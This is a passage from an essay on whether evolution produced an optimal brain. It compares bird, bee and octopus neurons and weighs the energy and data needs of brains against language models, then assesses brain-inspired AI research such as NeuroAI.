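In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this style of explanation in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Resting a dome on arches always creates them, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that the building can seem designed around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided animals into separate traits, assumed that selection had made each one for a purpose, and looked for another purpose whenever the first explanation failed. They thought that calling an awkward trait a compromise with some other need also protected this assumption from being proved wrong.

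Explanations of the brain's wiring are open to this complaint, because they can account for a short connection as saving wire and a long one as saving time. Jedlicka and colleagues reasonably caution that a cell that falls short of the predicted frontier may be serving a third function, but the same reasoning can be used to explain away a failed prediction.

The best way to defend a claim that evolution found the most efficient design is to make a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. Levy and Calvert's formula gave about 2,000 inputs per spike as the most efficient number, and a real figure of 200 or 20,000 would have been strong evidence against it. Researchers can make such a prediction for a single neuron because they can state what it does, how much energy it uses and how else it might have been built. No one can do this for a whole brain, because there are too many possible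 architectures to list and no agreed way to score them.

### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested a practical way to judge when drugs or genetic changes can improve on an evolved trait. They suggested asking why evolution hasn't already made the proposed improvement. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. An updated version, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe's *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), groups the good answers into evolutionary incapacity, altered trade-offs and value discordance.

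Evolutionary incapacity means that selection could not produce the trait, or has not had time to. Selection works by small steps, each of which must be useful or at least harmless. It can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though a larger set of changes would improve it. The human appendix may be an example. Early humans might have been better off without one, because it can become fatally infected. But a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so there may be no safe series of small steps from the present appendix to none.

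Evolution has also left the nervous system with some inefficient routes. A nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round a large artery and comes back up to the throat. In fish-like ancestors, the path past this artery was direct. The nerve grew longer as necks did, and in a giraffe the detour is several metres long. A shorter route would have needed less nerve tissue, but the nerve could not easily evolve to pass on the other side of the artery.

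Even an available improvement takes a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation for a mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 0.1 per cent and starts in one of every 10,000 copies of a gene. It needs about 9,200 generations to reach half of them. At 25 years per generation, that takes 230,000 years, and the climate, food supply and local diseases may all change in that time. Evolution probably can't produce some materials no matter how long it has. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no animal has a way to join them into a wire, and evolution could probably never have produced a silicon chip.

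Altered trade-offs are compromises that suited our ancestors but may not suit us. Food was one of the main constraints on our ancestors. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the energy a resting adult needs, and about 60 per cent in a newborn. According to Scientific American, the brains of great apes use only about 9 per cent, yet some still have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could feed larger brains only after they learned to cook, about 1.5 million years ago, because cooking releases more calories from food. The mother's pelvis, which had narrowed as our ancestors came to walk upright, also limited the size of a baby's head at birth. Supermarkets and caesarean sections have eased both limits, but too recently for the brain to have evolved in response.

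Value discordance is the gap between what people want and what natural selection favors, which is reproduction. A peacock's tail hinders it but spreads because peahens prefer it, and peafowl as a species would probably do better without it. Thinking likewise spread only so far as it helped people survive and have children. Selection has hardly acted on literacy and formal mathematics because they are so recent, and Bostrom and colleagues would therefore not be surprised if fairly small changes to the brain greatly improved both. Better mathematics might mean a weaker sense of smell or less ability to notice movement. Many office workers would accept that trade, but few hunters could manage with it.

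### The test applied to working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use at once, such as the first half of a sum. A common estimate is that adults can hold about four unrelated items. Holding ten might seem better, so applying the test means explaining why people can't already do that.

One explanation for the small capacity of working memory is that the brain's energy budget drastically restricts it, as Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) claim in *Less is More*. If so, the trade-off has changed now that food is easier to get, and a larger capacity might be well worth some extra food. Bullmore's results fit this explanation, because the people with better working memory had more direct connections, which take energy and space. But Cohen and colleagues assert the link without measuring it, and it's unclear how much energy it would take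 to hold a fifth or sixth item in memory.

The limit on working memory might also be useful. Cohen and colleagues argue that scarce capacity forces people to break hard problems into simpler ones and to look for general patterns. For example, someone learning a complicated route may remember a few intermediate steps instead of the whole path. A child who could hold far more might memorise examples and be slower to find the rule behind them. In that case, enlarging working memory would have a hidden drawback, and the test would give us a reason to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues are similarly cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy.

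A larger working memory may also have failed to evolve because it would require changes to several circuits at once, which selection would be unlikely to produce together, although there is no direct evidence for this. Or it might have been of little use before people had tasks such as adding up accounts and reading contracts.

The test can't show whether four items is the best number, because nobody knows which of these answers is right. If working memory is small because food was scarce, someone designing a machine with a power supply has no reason to copy the limit. But copying it might help if working memory is small because a tight limit encourages abstraction.

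### Parrots and crows

Comparing animal species is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on brain design. Crows and parrots have brains of about 10 to 20 grams, compared with 400 grams for a chimpanzee, yet Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) reports that the birds' mental abilities are comparable to a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compared ravens with apes directly and found that they had similar skills in both areas.

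Much of the explanation seems to be that birds have more neurons packed into their brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and his colleagues estimated their numbers by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. *Bird brains*, a commentary, reports that songbirds (a group that includes crows) and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. A large share of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Olkowicz and his colleagues found about 1.2 billion pallial neurons in a raven and 1.9 billion in a blue-and-yellow macaw. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion, in a brain several times heavier.

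Birds also divide their neurons differently between brain regions. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for every 100 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, parrots have 160 in the pallium, songbirds have 98 and mammals have 26.

Parrots and crows have more neurons per gram of brain than primates, so by that measure their brains are better designed. This is probably because they fly, and every extra gram takes energy to keep in the air. They also seem to do more thinking per gram, but neuron counts alone can't prove it. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that birds with more pallial neurons tend to innovate more, so the counts are informative among birds, but they are a much rougher guide between distantly related groups. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that neuron counts are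 too loosely linked to behaviour for one to be inferred from the other. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that birds need more neurons than mammals to do the same work, because they lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian cortex. If that is right, some of the extra neurons only make up for the missing long-distance links.

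### Cheap neurons in pigeons

A brain with so many neurons should need a lot of energy. In mammals, the brain's energy use rises almost in proportion to its number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found nearly constant glucose use per neuron across six species. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, tested whether this also holds for birds. They scanned the brains of awake and anaesthetised pigeons, using a radioactive tracer to show where the glucose was going. As Scientific American explains, the scans gave the glucose used per gram of tissue, which the researchers divided by Olkowicz's count of neurons per gram. A pigeon neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian one.

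Bird neurons are smaller, so the researchers expected some saving, but not such a large one. Onur Güntürkün, who led the team, thinks birds' higher body temperature may account for part of it and unknown factors for the rest. If temperature does matter, part of the saving depends on the bird eating more to stay warm.

This is the strongest evidence from any animal that evolution could make neurons that use less energy than mammalian ones. Whether mammalian neurons are less efficient depends on how much work each neuron does. If it took three pigeon neurons to do the work of one mammalian neuron, the energy for that work would be the same, but nobody has measured how many it takes. The result may not apply to the cleverest birds. Pigeons generally have fewer neurons than parrots and songbirds, according to *Investigation of structural and neurobiochemical differences in brains*, so a crow's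 neurons would need their own measurements.

### The honeybee and the octopus

A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has roughly a million neurons, yet the bee searches nearly ten square kilometres for food and finds its way home. Scientific American reports that bees can navigate mazes and landscapes as well as mammals can, and that an elephant's brain is five million times larger than a bee's. Relative to brain weight, bees navigate far better than elephants or people. But these experiments measured success at particular tasks, and no bee has shown anything like an ape's range of skills. The results are good evidence that some impressive behaviour needs very little brain and that much of a mammal's brain must be doing something else, but they don't show that a larger brain built like a bee's would think better than ours.

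By the usual estimates, an octopus has about 500 million neurons, with well over half in its arms. Experiments show that an arm can carry out much of a reaching movement without detailed instructions from the brain. This arrangement suits the animal because a soft arm can bend anywhere along its length, and controlling it entirely from the head would take a great many long axons. Octopus axons also lack myelin, so they must be thick to carry signals quickly. Handling the details inside the arm reduces the need for long axons and saves time. However, neuron counts and studies of movement don't measure how much energy an octopus uses to solve a problem. On present evidence, its brain is a different trade-off that suits its body and has no clear advantage for thinking in general.

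### Separate evolution, similar circuits

The mammalian cortex is a sheet of layers, whereas most of the bird pallium consists of clusters. *NSF Workshop Report*, a survey of research on animal intelligence, says these structures evolved independently, though some sensory parts of the bird pallium have something like layers and columns. The wiring between regions is also similar. *Connectomes* reports that the main modules of the pigeon forebrain correspond in function to those in humans.

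In 2025 the journal Science published two studies that looked for the origin of these similarities in developing brains. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed sensory circuits as they formed in chicks, geckos and mice. Circuits with equivalent functions in adults grew from neurons that appeared at different times and in different regions of the embryo. The team concluded that birds and mammals had probably evolved similar circuits independently. Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types and found that chickens share most of their inhibitory types with mammals and reptiles, but that their excitatory types have diverged outside the hippocampus.

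When separate lineages evolve the same solution, it is usually because the solution is good. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals share the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. The magazine suggests that evolution may have found an optimal design for a brain. This is plausible for small circuits but much less so for the brain's overall layout, because ravens lack the layered cortex of mammals and still solve many of the same problems as apes. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* also concludes from studies of birds that complex thinking doesn't require the architecture of a mammal's brain.

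Even if these animals' brains all had the same design, that would be evidence only about the designs that natural selection could try. Their brains are all made of neurons, which have to grow into place inside an embryo. None of their ancestors could have had copper wiring, or a brain that someone assembled before switching it on.

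## How does the brain compare with machines that do the same work?

Machines are free of the limits that growth and ancestry put on brains, because engineers can use copper wires and can assemble a whole computer before they switch it on. For most of the history of computing, no machine could hold a conversation or solve an unfamiliar problem in mathematics, so nobody could tell whether this freedom made machines more efficient than brains at such tasks. Language models now do both, so researchers can compare the energy, time and experience that a brain and a machine need for the same result.

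### What machines could do in autumn 2026

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, tested 86 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The tasks included science questions, programming, the use of software tools and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour exam for school students who did well in an earlier round. Twenty-nine of the set-ups they tested solved at least 80 per cent of the AIME problems, which only a small minority of the students manage. These results are a low estimate of what machines could do at the time, because Yang and Armour could not measure closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

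Some AI systems also do research. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Qiushi Engine, that read the literature, devised training methods and ran experiments for a contest in training language models on very little text. In September 2026 one of its models had the highest score on the public leaderboard for the category that allowed the least text. The account of how independently the system worked comes from its makers.

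Machines are weaker at work that requires lasting learning. A chatbot can use a fact given to it in a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the fact is gone in the next conversation unless a separate program has stored it. Olin-Ammentorp also thinks that AI performs badly in unpredictable physical surroundings, where animals thrive. A comparison based on language and mathematics therefore favours machines.

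### Energy per word

People converse at about 200 words a minute and the brain uses 20 watts, so a spoken word takes about 6 joules. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, counting two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

Comparing single operations gives the opposite result. By the estimates of energy per synaptic event, the brain manages 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion events per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips that Olin-Ammentorp looked at perform fewer operations per second per watt than even the low end of that range. A few that work with short 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or pass it. If the trend in chip efficiency continues, a digital multiplication may take no more energy than a synaptic event within about ten years.

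Both results can be right because the brain performs far more operations per word. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate that one token takes about a trillion operations. They count 0.75 words per token, so a word takes about 1.3 trillion. In the 0.3 seconds that a person takes to say a word, the brain has 21 trillion to 210 trillion synaptic events, about 16 to 160 times as many. Many of these events have nothing to do with the word, and Olin-Ammentorp admits that equating a synaptic event with a multiplication is crude. Energy per word is the more useful measure because people and machines both produce words.

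### Why machines need many users

The machines' low energy per word depends on batching, which means fetching a model's weights from memory once for many users' requests. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a model with 10 gigabytes of weights. The H100's main cache, a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, holds only 50 megabytes, so nearly all the weights sit in slower memory, which delivers at most 3.3 terabytes per second. Fetching them once takes about 3 milliseconds, enough time for the chip to do far more arithmetic than one user's token requires.

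Yang and Armour tested seven set-ups without batching, giving a server with eight H100 chips one request at a time. The server's output was about an eleventh of what it was with batching, but its power fell only by about a third, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average. The set-ups used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, or about 13 to 44 joules per word, compared with the brain's 6 joules per word. A smaller machine might use less energy, since one user doesn't need an eight-chip server.

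A brain doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, so it is efficient with a single stream of thought, although a person can't answer a hundred callers at once. Machines therefore use less energy per word than a brain only in busy data centres, where each fetch of the weights serves many requests. A robot that works alone and has to react immediately can't wait for other requests to fill a batch.

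### A 500-word answer

The brain uses 3,000 joules in the two and a half minutes it takes to speak 500 words at the usual rate. For machines, Litowitz and colleagues cite measurements from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, or 0.36 to 7.2 joules, and use 1.8 joules in their own calculations. A 500-word answer would take 240 joules at the low end of that range and 4,800 at the high end, so whether the machine uses less energy than the brain depends on which measurement one chooses.

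Direct measurements are more reliable, although they vary too. Yang and Armour found that energy per token varied by a factor of 3 to 10 between models on the same hardware, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenth. One model with 235 billion weights used about 3 joules per token when serving many users. A 500-word answer is about 667 tokens, so this model would need about 2,000 joules to write one, a third less than the brain.

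That figure covers only the AI chips. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that the total energy it uses to serve a model, including other computers, idle machines and cooling, is about 1.7 times what the active AI chips use. On that basis the answer takes 3,400 joules, which is slightly more than the brain uses, but the estimates are too rough for that difference to matter.

Many models now produce a long chain of reasoning, which may be hidden from the user, before they answer. If a model first writes 10,000 reasoning tokens at 3 joules each, the chips would use 32,000 joules for the reasoning and the answer together, more than ten times what the brain uses while speaking. The real figure could be higher, because later tokens take more energy than early ones. The machine keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and as this record grows, fewer users fit in a batch. In Yang and Armour's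 longest runs, the last tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first 8,000.

But people also think before they speak. A person could think in silence for 24 minutes and then speak for two and a half before their brain used the 32,000 joules that the chips use. If the question would take a person an hour to work out, the machine again uses less energy. Which one uses less therefore depends on how hard the question is for each, and a question that is hard for a person may be easy for a machine.

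The AIME allows a comparison of the energy that brains and machines use to get the same result. A brain running at 20 watts uses 60 watt-hours over the three-hour exam, so a student who solves 12 of the 15 problems uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer. Among the machines that got at least 80 per cent, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient machine used less than a third as much energy as this student's brain, and the least efficient used ten times as much. Adding Google's overhead would bring the most efficient machine to about 2.6 watt-hours, still well below the student's 5.

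Such a wide range suggests that much of the energy machines use is avoidable. In Yang and Armour's main comparison, only 21 of 82 set-ups were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other set-up did better on score or energy without doing worse on the other. One model used 27 times as much energy as another that scored slightly higher. Hidden reasoning also often adds little to the score for the energy it uses. Switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, and 8 of the 44 set-ups scored lower with it. Some of those losses came from a limit on answer length, which cut the reasoning off before it reached a result.

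Electricity is also a small part of what machines cost. Yang and Armour estimate that, for the same output, the AI chips would cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power. These prices are consistent with Steven Byrnes's expectation that chips would run short before electricity. A company choosing between a person and a machine has little reason to care which uses less energy.

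### Energy for learning

The brain has a much clearer lead in learning. The whole human body, running at 100 watts, uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp finds that this is roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a single training run for a leading model uses tens of gigawatt-hours. At 20 gigawatt-hours, one run would use as much energy as about 900 people use from birth to age 25.

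Part of the difference comes from how each system changes its weights. Experience mainly alters synapses in the parts of the brain involved in that experience. The standard method of training a language model repeatedly calculates an adjustment for every weight, throughout the training text. Olin-Ammentorp knew of no method for efficiently selecting and updating only the weights worth changing in a large language model.

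### Words heard and words read

A child also needs far fewer words than a language model. BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on limited text, sets its main limit at 100 million words to match what a child might hear. Its organisers say that Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word that a 13-year-old has heard. Current models still typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

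The contest shows how much of the gap better training methods can close. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its third round, in which entrants could train models on 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and go through them at most ten times. One test presented pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked whether a model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Some of the small models did about as well on it as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. A machine therefore seems able to learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

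Tests of understanding were harder. On one set, which included judging whether one sentence follows from another, every entry did worse than both people and Llama. Another test, presented in a paper at the same meeting, measured whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. Small models also can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

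Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word category, the best contest entry averaged 36.6, below the 43.5 scored by one of the organisers' comparison models, which was built on the previous year's winning design. In the 10-million-word category, the best entry averaged 42.3, above the strongest comparison model's 37.4. The 2025 winners mostly changed the training method or the architecture. In both categories, models that used more computation did not reliably score higher.

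On 8 September, Qiushi Engine's model led the 10-million-word category of the 2026 round with an average of 42.25 over nine measures. Some of these measure how closely a model resembles human readers and learners, so the average isn't a percentage of correct answers. The ten leading models listed by Yang and colleagues scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5. Those models had learned almost nothing about the physical world from 10 million words. In the multilingual category, Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their entry was in first place when they submitted it, 11 points above the organisers' model. Its preparation consisted mostly of summarising the English text and translating it into Dutch and Chinese.

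Edman and Fraser also mention that some of the more child-like material in the contest, such as speech addressed to children, makes models do worse on standard tests. Children plainly learn from such speech, which suggests that they get something from the situation that isn't in the transcript. A toddler who hears "put the cup down" is usually holding the cup. The 2026 rules also let contestants use feedback from a larger teacher model trained on far more text, so even a high score wouldn't prove that a machine had learned from only as much language as a child gets.

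Children take in more data than language models do if everything that reaches the senses is counted. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of a billion bits per second, the senses would take in about 2.4 × 10^17 bits in thirteen years of 14 waking hours a day, over 3,000 times as many as it takes to store 1.4 trillion words of text. Most of this data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak, so the quantity alone can't explain why children need so few words. The brain learns far more per word than language models do, but nobody has shown that it learns more per bit of sensory data.

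### Memory, speed and copying

The brain has much more room than an AI chip to store what it learns. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by the 4.7 bits that each may hold and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI chips holds 288 gigabytes, less than a 200th of the lower figure. Large models spread their weights over several chips, but a trillion weights at 8 bits each take up only one terabyte. It's unclear how much of the brain's capacity holds knowledge. A language model can answer factual questions on more subjects than any one person can, with a small fraction of the storage.

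Machines are faster than the brain, but the difference in useful output is much smaller than the difference in raw speed. A neuron can fire at most around a thousand times per second, whereas a processor's clock ticks billions of times. In Yang and Armour's tests with one user at a time, the server produced 71 to 190 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take 4 to 9 seconds. If the model generated 10,000 hidden tokens first, the answer would take 1 to 2.5 minutes. A person who could answer without stopping to think would finish at about the same time as the slowest of these models.

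The largest difference is that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly and send them anywhere. Sending a terabyte of weights at 10 billion bits per second would take about 13 minutes. Nobody can read out the weights of a human brain, so people have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration. At 10 bits per second, the estimated rate of human behaviour, transmitting even 59 terabytes would take about 1.5 million years. A teacher needs to pass on only a tiny part of that, because the pupil's brain is already much like the teacher's, but each new doctor still spends years learning what other doctors know.

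Copying a trained model makes up for much of the energy used to train it. A 20-gigawatt-hour training run is wasteful if the model does the work of one person. But if its copies do the work of more than about 900 people who would each need 25 years of upbringing, training takes less energy per worker than upbringing. Copying also spreads any mistake in the weights to every copy, whereas people who learned separately are less likely to share a mistake.

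### What should count?

These comparisons depend on which energy one counts towards the answer. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain because a person can't switch parts of it off. That reason seems to apply to the whole body too, since no brain can work without one. The table applies several choices to the same 500-word answer. It spreads the energy used in 25 years of upbringing over 40 years of waking life at 16 hours a day, which adds about 94 watts. For the machine's training, it uses the share that Yang and Armour cite for Google, where about three fifths of the energy for machine learning goes to running models and the rest to training them.

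| What counts | Energy for 500 words |
|---|---|
| Brain while speaking | 3,000 joules |
| Whole body while speaking | 15,000 joules |
| Whole body and a share of upbringing | 29,000 joules |
| AI chips serving many users | 2,000 joules |
| Chips and data centre | 3,400 joules |
| Chips, data centre and a share of training | 5,700 joules |
| The same, with 10,000 hidden tokens | 91,000 joules |

When only the brain and the data centre are counted, the person and the machine use nearly the same amount of energy. When the person's upbringing and the machine's training are also counted, the machine uses about a fifth as much energy as the person. A person who answers at once is still more efficient than a machine that does hidden reasoning first, but can now think silently for only about five minutes, instead of 24, before the machine becomes more efficient.

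The result depends as much on how we divide up the energy used in an upbringing as on whether we include it. Litowitz and colleagues cite an average of 16,000 spoken words per day. If an upbringing produced only 40 years of talk at that rate, its energy would add about 340 joules to each word, or 170,000 joules to the answer. Assigning all of that energy to speech is unreasonable, because an upbringing also prepares people for everything they do without speaking.

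There is a good case for counting only the extra energy needed to produce an answer. A person who says nothing for two and a half minutes uses nearly as much energy as one who speaks, and the energy used to raise that person would have been used anyway. Counted this way, a person's answer takes almost no energy. An extra request to a machine that is already serving a batch also takes little, because the chip has to fetch the weights anyway. This method suits someone deciding whether to ask a person or a machine today, but someone deciding whether to build another data centre needs to count all the energy the machines require, because they would not otherwise exist.

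The energy used during evolution is harder to include in the comparison. If 10,000 human ancestors were alive at any time over a million years, each using 100 watts, together they would have used about 8,800 terawatt-hours, roughly twice the electricity that the United States generated in 2023. Any machine would look efficient next to a single brain if all of this energy were counted toward that brain. Divided among the 8 billion people now alive, it comes to 1.1 megawatt-hours each, a twentieth of the energy used in an upbringing. Machines also depend on this evolutionary history, because evolved brains designed them and wrote the text they train on.

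Evolution may matter more when comparing data than when comparing energy. A newborn's brain already has a layout and ways of learning that suited its ancestors, whereas a language model usually starts from random weights, so it may be misleading to say that a child learns from only 100 million words. But the size of the genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes, which is nearly 80,000 times too small to specify 59 terabytes of synapses. Genes can set up the brain's general plan and its rules for learning, but most of the detail has to come from elsewhere, including experience.

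The people who wrote a model's training text also used energy. If they wrote 1,000 words an hour, a trillion words would take a billion hours, and at 100 watts per body that is 100 gigawatt-hours, five times the energy assumed for the training run. Including it would raise the machine's total for a 500-word answer without hidden reasoning from 5,700 to about 17,000 joules. That is more than the speaker's whole body uses, but less than the speaker's total with upbringing included. However, the writers mostly wrote for human readers and would have used the energy even if no one had trained a model. The 22 megawatt-hours for an upbringing also leave out the energy used by teachers and by the people who wrote the books that schoolchildren learn from.

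## Does modelling intelligence on the brain assume that the brain is optimal?

Language models now do some of what the brain does, with a different substrate, architecture and way of learning, yet many researchers still base their theories of intelligence on the brain. Critics object that this makes one species' brain the standard for all thinking, which would be reasonable only if that brain were the best possible. They have a good case against some claims about the brain, but most brain-based research makes a much weaker assumption than that the brain is optimal.

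### The argument in five premises

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, objects that engineers who copy the brain's machinery presume that a brain-like structure is the source of intelligence. Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, warns that they will copy the brain's weaknesses too. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, make a similar complaint about the idea of an "agent", which they think researchers took from human psychology without checking that intelligence requires it. Written out in full, the charge has five premises:

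1. Some researchers base their theory of intelligence only on how the human brain works.
2. The human brain is one product of evolution, and many of its features have more to do with ancestry, food or materials than with the demands of thinking.
3. A single example cannot show which of its features intelligence requires.
4. These researchers therefore treat accidental features of the brain as requirements of intelligence.
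5. Treating them as requirements makes sense only if the brain is the best possible design.

The conclusion is that these researchers assume the brain is optimal.

Contrary to premise 1, few researchers rely on the human brain alone. Many also study worms, flies, fish and rodents, and nobody copies a whole brain. In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the joke in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* to explain why every modeller has to leave something out. Choosing what to leave out takes some prior idea of what intelligence needs.

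Premise 2 has good support. Scarce food and the width of the pelvis limited the size of the human brain, and neither has anything to do with what thinking requires. Identifying which particular features are accidents is much harder, as the uncertainty over working memory shows.

Premise 3 would be a serious problem if a single brain were the only evidence. But ravens, which have no layered cortex, solve many of the same problems as apes, so those problems don't require one. Engineers can also run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its contribution. If a network does just as well without a feature borrowed from the brain, the task doesn't require that feature.

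Premise 4 is true only of researchers who say that intelligence requires a feature because the brain has it, not of those who merely try the feature first. Premise 5 is wrong even about the researchers who make that claim, because being necessary is different from being optimal. Every car needs brakes, including a badly designed one, so a mechanic can learn this from one car without assuming that the car is any good. Conversely, the most economical car may have a hybrid engine, but other cars run without one.

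So the argument fails as stated. It becomes sound, but applies to fewer researchers, if we replace premise 5 with the claim that treating the brain's features as requirements assumes that nothing could think without them. Researchers who make that assumption without testing it cannot rebut the criticism.

### Narrowing the search

The best reply to the critics is that a designer needs a starting point. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) assume that there are a vast number of possible designs for it, very few of which would work. They recommend studying the human brain because it was the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible.

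A made-up example shows how much copying parts of the brain's design could help. Suppose a designer faces 40 yes-or-no choices, which allow about a trillion designs, and only a thousand of those designs can think. If the designer picks a million designs at random, the chance that at least one works is about one in a thousand. If the designer copies the brain on 20 of the choices, about a million designs remain, and at least one of them works because the brain is among them.

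This reasoning assumes that the brain works, not that it works well. Copying the brain's features may even rule out every better design, since a better one might differ on one of those features. The reasoning also assumes that the copied features will still work in another substrate. If an arrangement that suits neurons fails on a chip, copying it no longer guarantees a working design.

The reply was also stronger in 2017, before language models could hold conversations and solve hard exam problems. People disagree about whether these models have general intelligence, so in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) could still call the brain the only example that everyone accepts. But as machines become more capable, designers can start from them and need the brain less.

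### The NeuroAI programme

NeuroAI is a research programme that uses findings about brains to design AI and uses AI to model brains. Its best-known statement is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The group expects that a better understanding of how neurons compute will reveal the basic ingredients of intelligence.

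They look for those ingredients mainly in abilities that people share with other animals. In their view, even simple circuits for sensing and moving have some flexibility and ability to generalise from a few observations. They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. *Bio-inspired AI* (2024) also recommends this test as a better measure of intelligence than language or games.

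None of this assumes that the brain is optimal. Zador and colleagues want to save time by using the results of evolution's long search, which would be worthwhile even if those results fell well short of the best design. They also say that the greatest challenge is to identify which details of the brain matter for AI and which researchers can ignore, and they would have less reason to ignore any details if they thought the whole brain was optimal.

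Their argument from energy also supports a weaker claim than that the brain is optimal. Training a language model takes much more energy than a brain uses, which is a good reason to think that more energy-efficient ways of learning exist. But it doesn't show that the brain's way is the most efficient.

Zador and colleagues come closer to claiming that AI must follow biology when they discuss abstract thought. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that such thought works only because much older knowledge about sensing and moving supports it. They infer that, in building general AI, matching animals' abilities would take considerably more work than going from there to human-level intelligence. Language models have since learned to solve exam mathematics without first mastering an animal's skills, which is evidence against the strong form of this view. Its supporters can answer that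 the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so acquired knowledge they could not have gained for themselves.

### Claims that need more than a working brain

In a later version of the programme, Feather and colleagues want models to match the brain's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Researchers would record several brains under the same conditions, such as viewing the same pictures, and measure how much they differ. A model would pass if it differed from the brains by no more than they differ from one another.

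This is a sensible test for a model of the brain. Feather and colleagues accept that the brain is "not necessarily the ceiling of intelligence", but they also call meeting its standard "a necessary step before we can surpass it". That is almost trivial if they mean its standard of performance. If they mean its internal activity, pocket calculators already surpass the brain at arithmetic without matching it. A machine with superhuman abilities would fail their test, because its behaviour would be easy to tell from a person's.

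The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, saw the same difficulty in his own test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a person pretending to be a machine. A machine might likewise fail the test while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing considered this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can pass. The test can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but not good evidence that it doesn't.

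The table sets out how much different claims about a feature of the brain assume.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Engineers should try this feature, because the brain has it | The feature helps the brain and might help a machine |
| Engineers should keep working on this feature even though it performs badly so far | The brain uses it well, and a machine could too |
| Nothing can be intelligent without this feature | The feature is necessary |
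| Copying this feature will produce the best machine | The feature is optimal for the machine's purpose and constraints |

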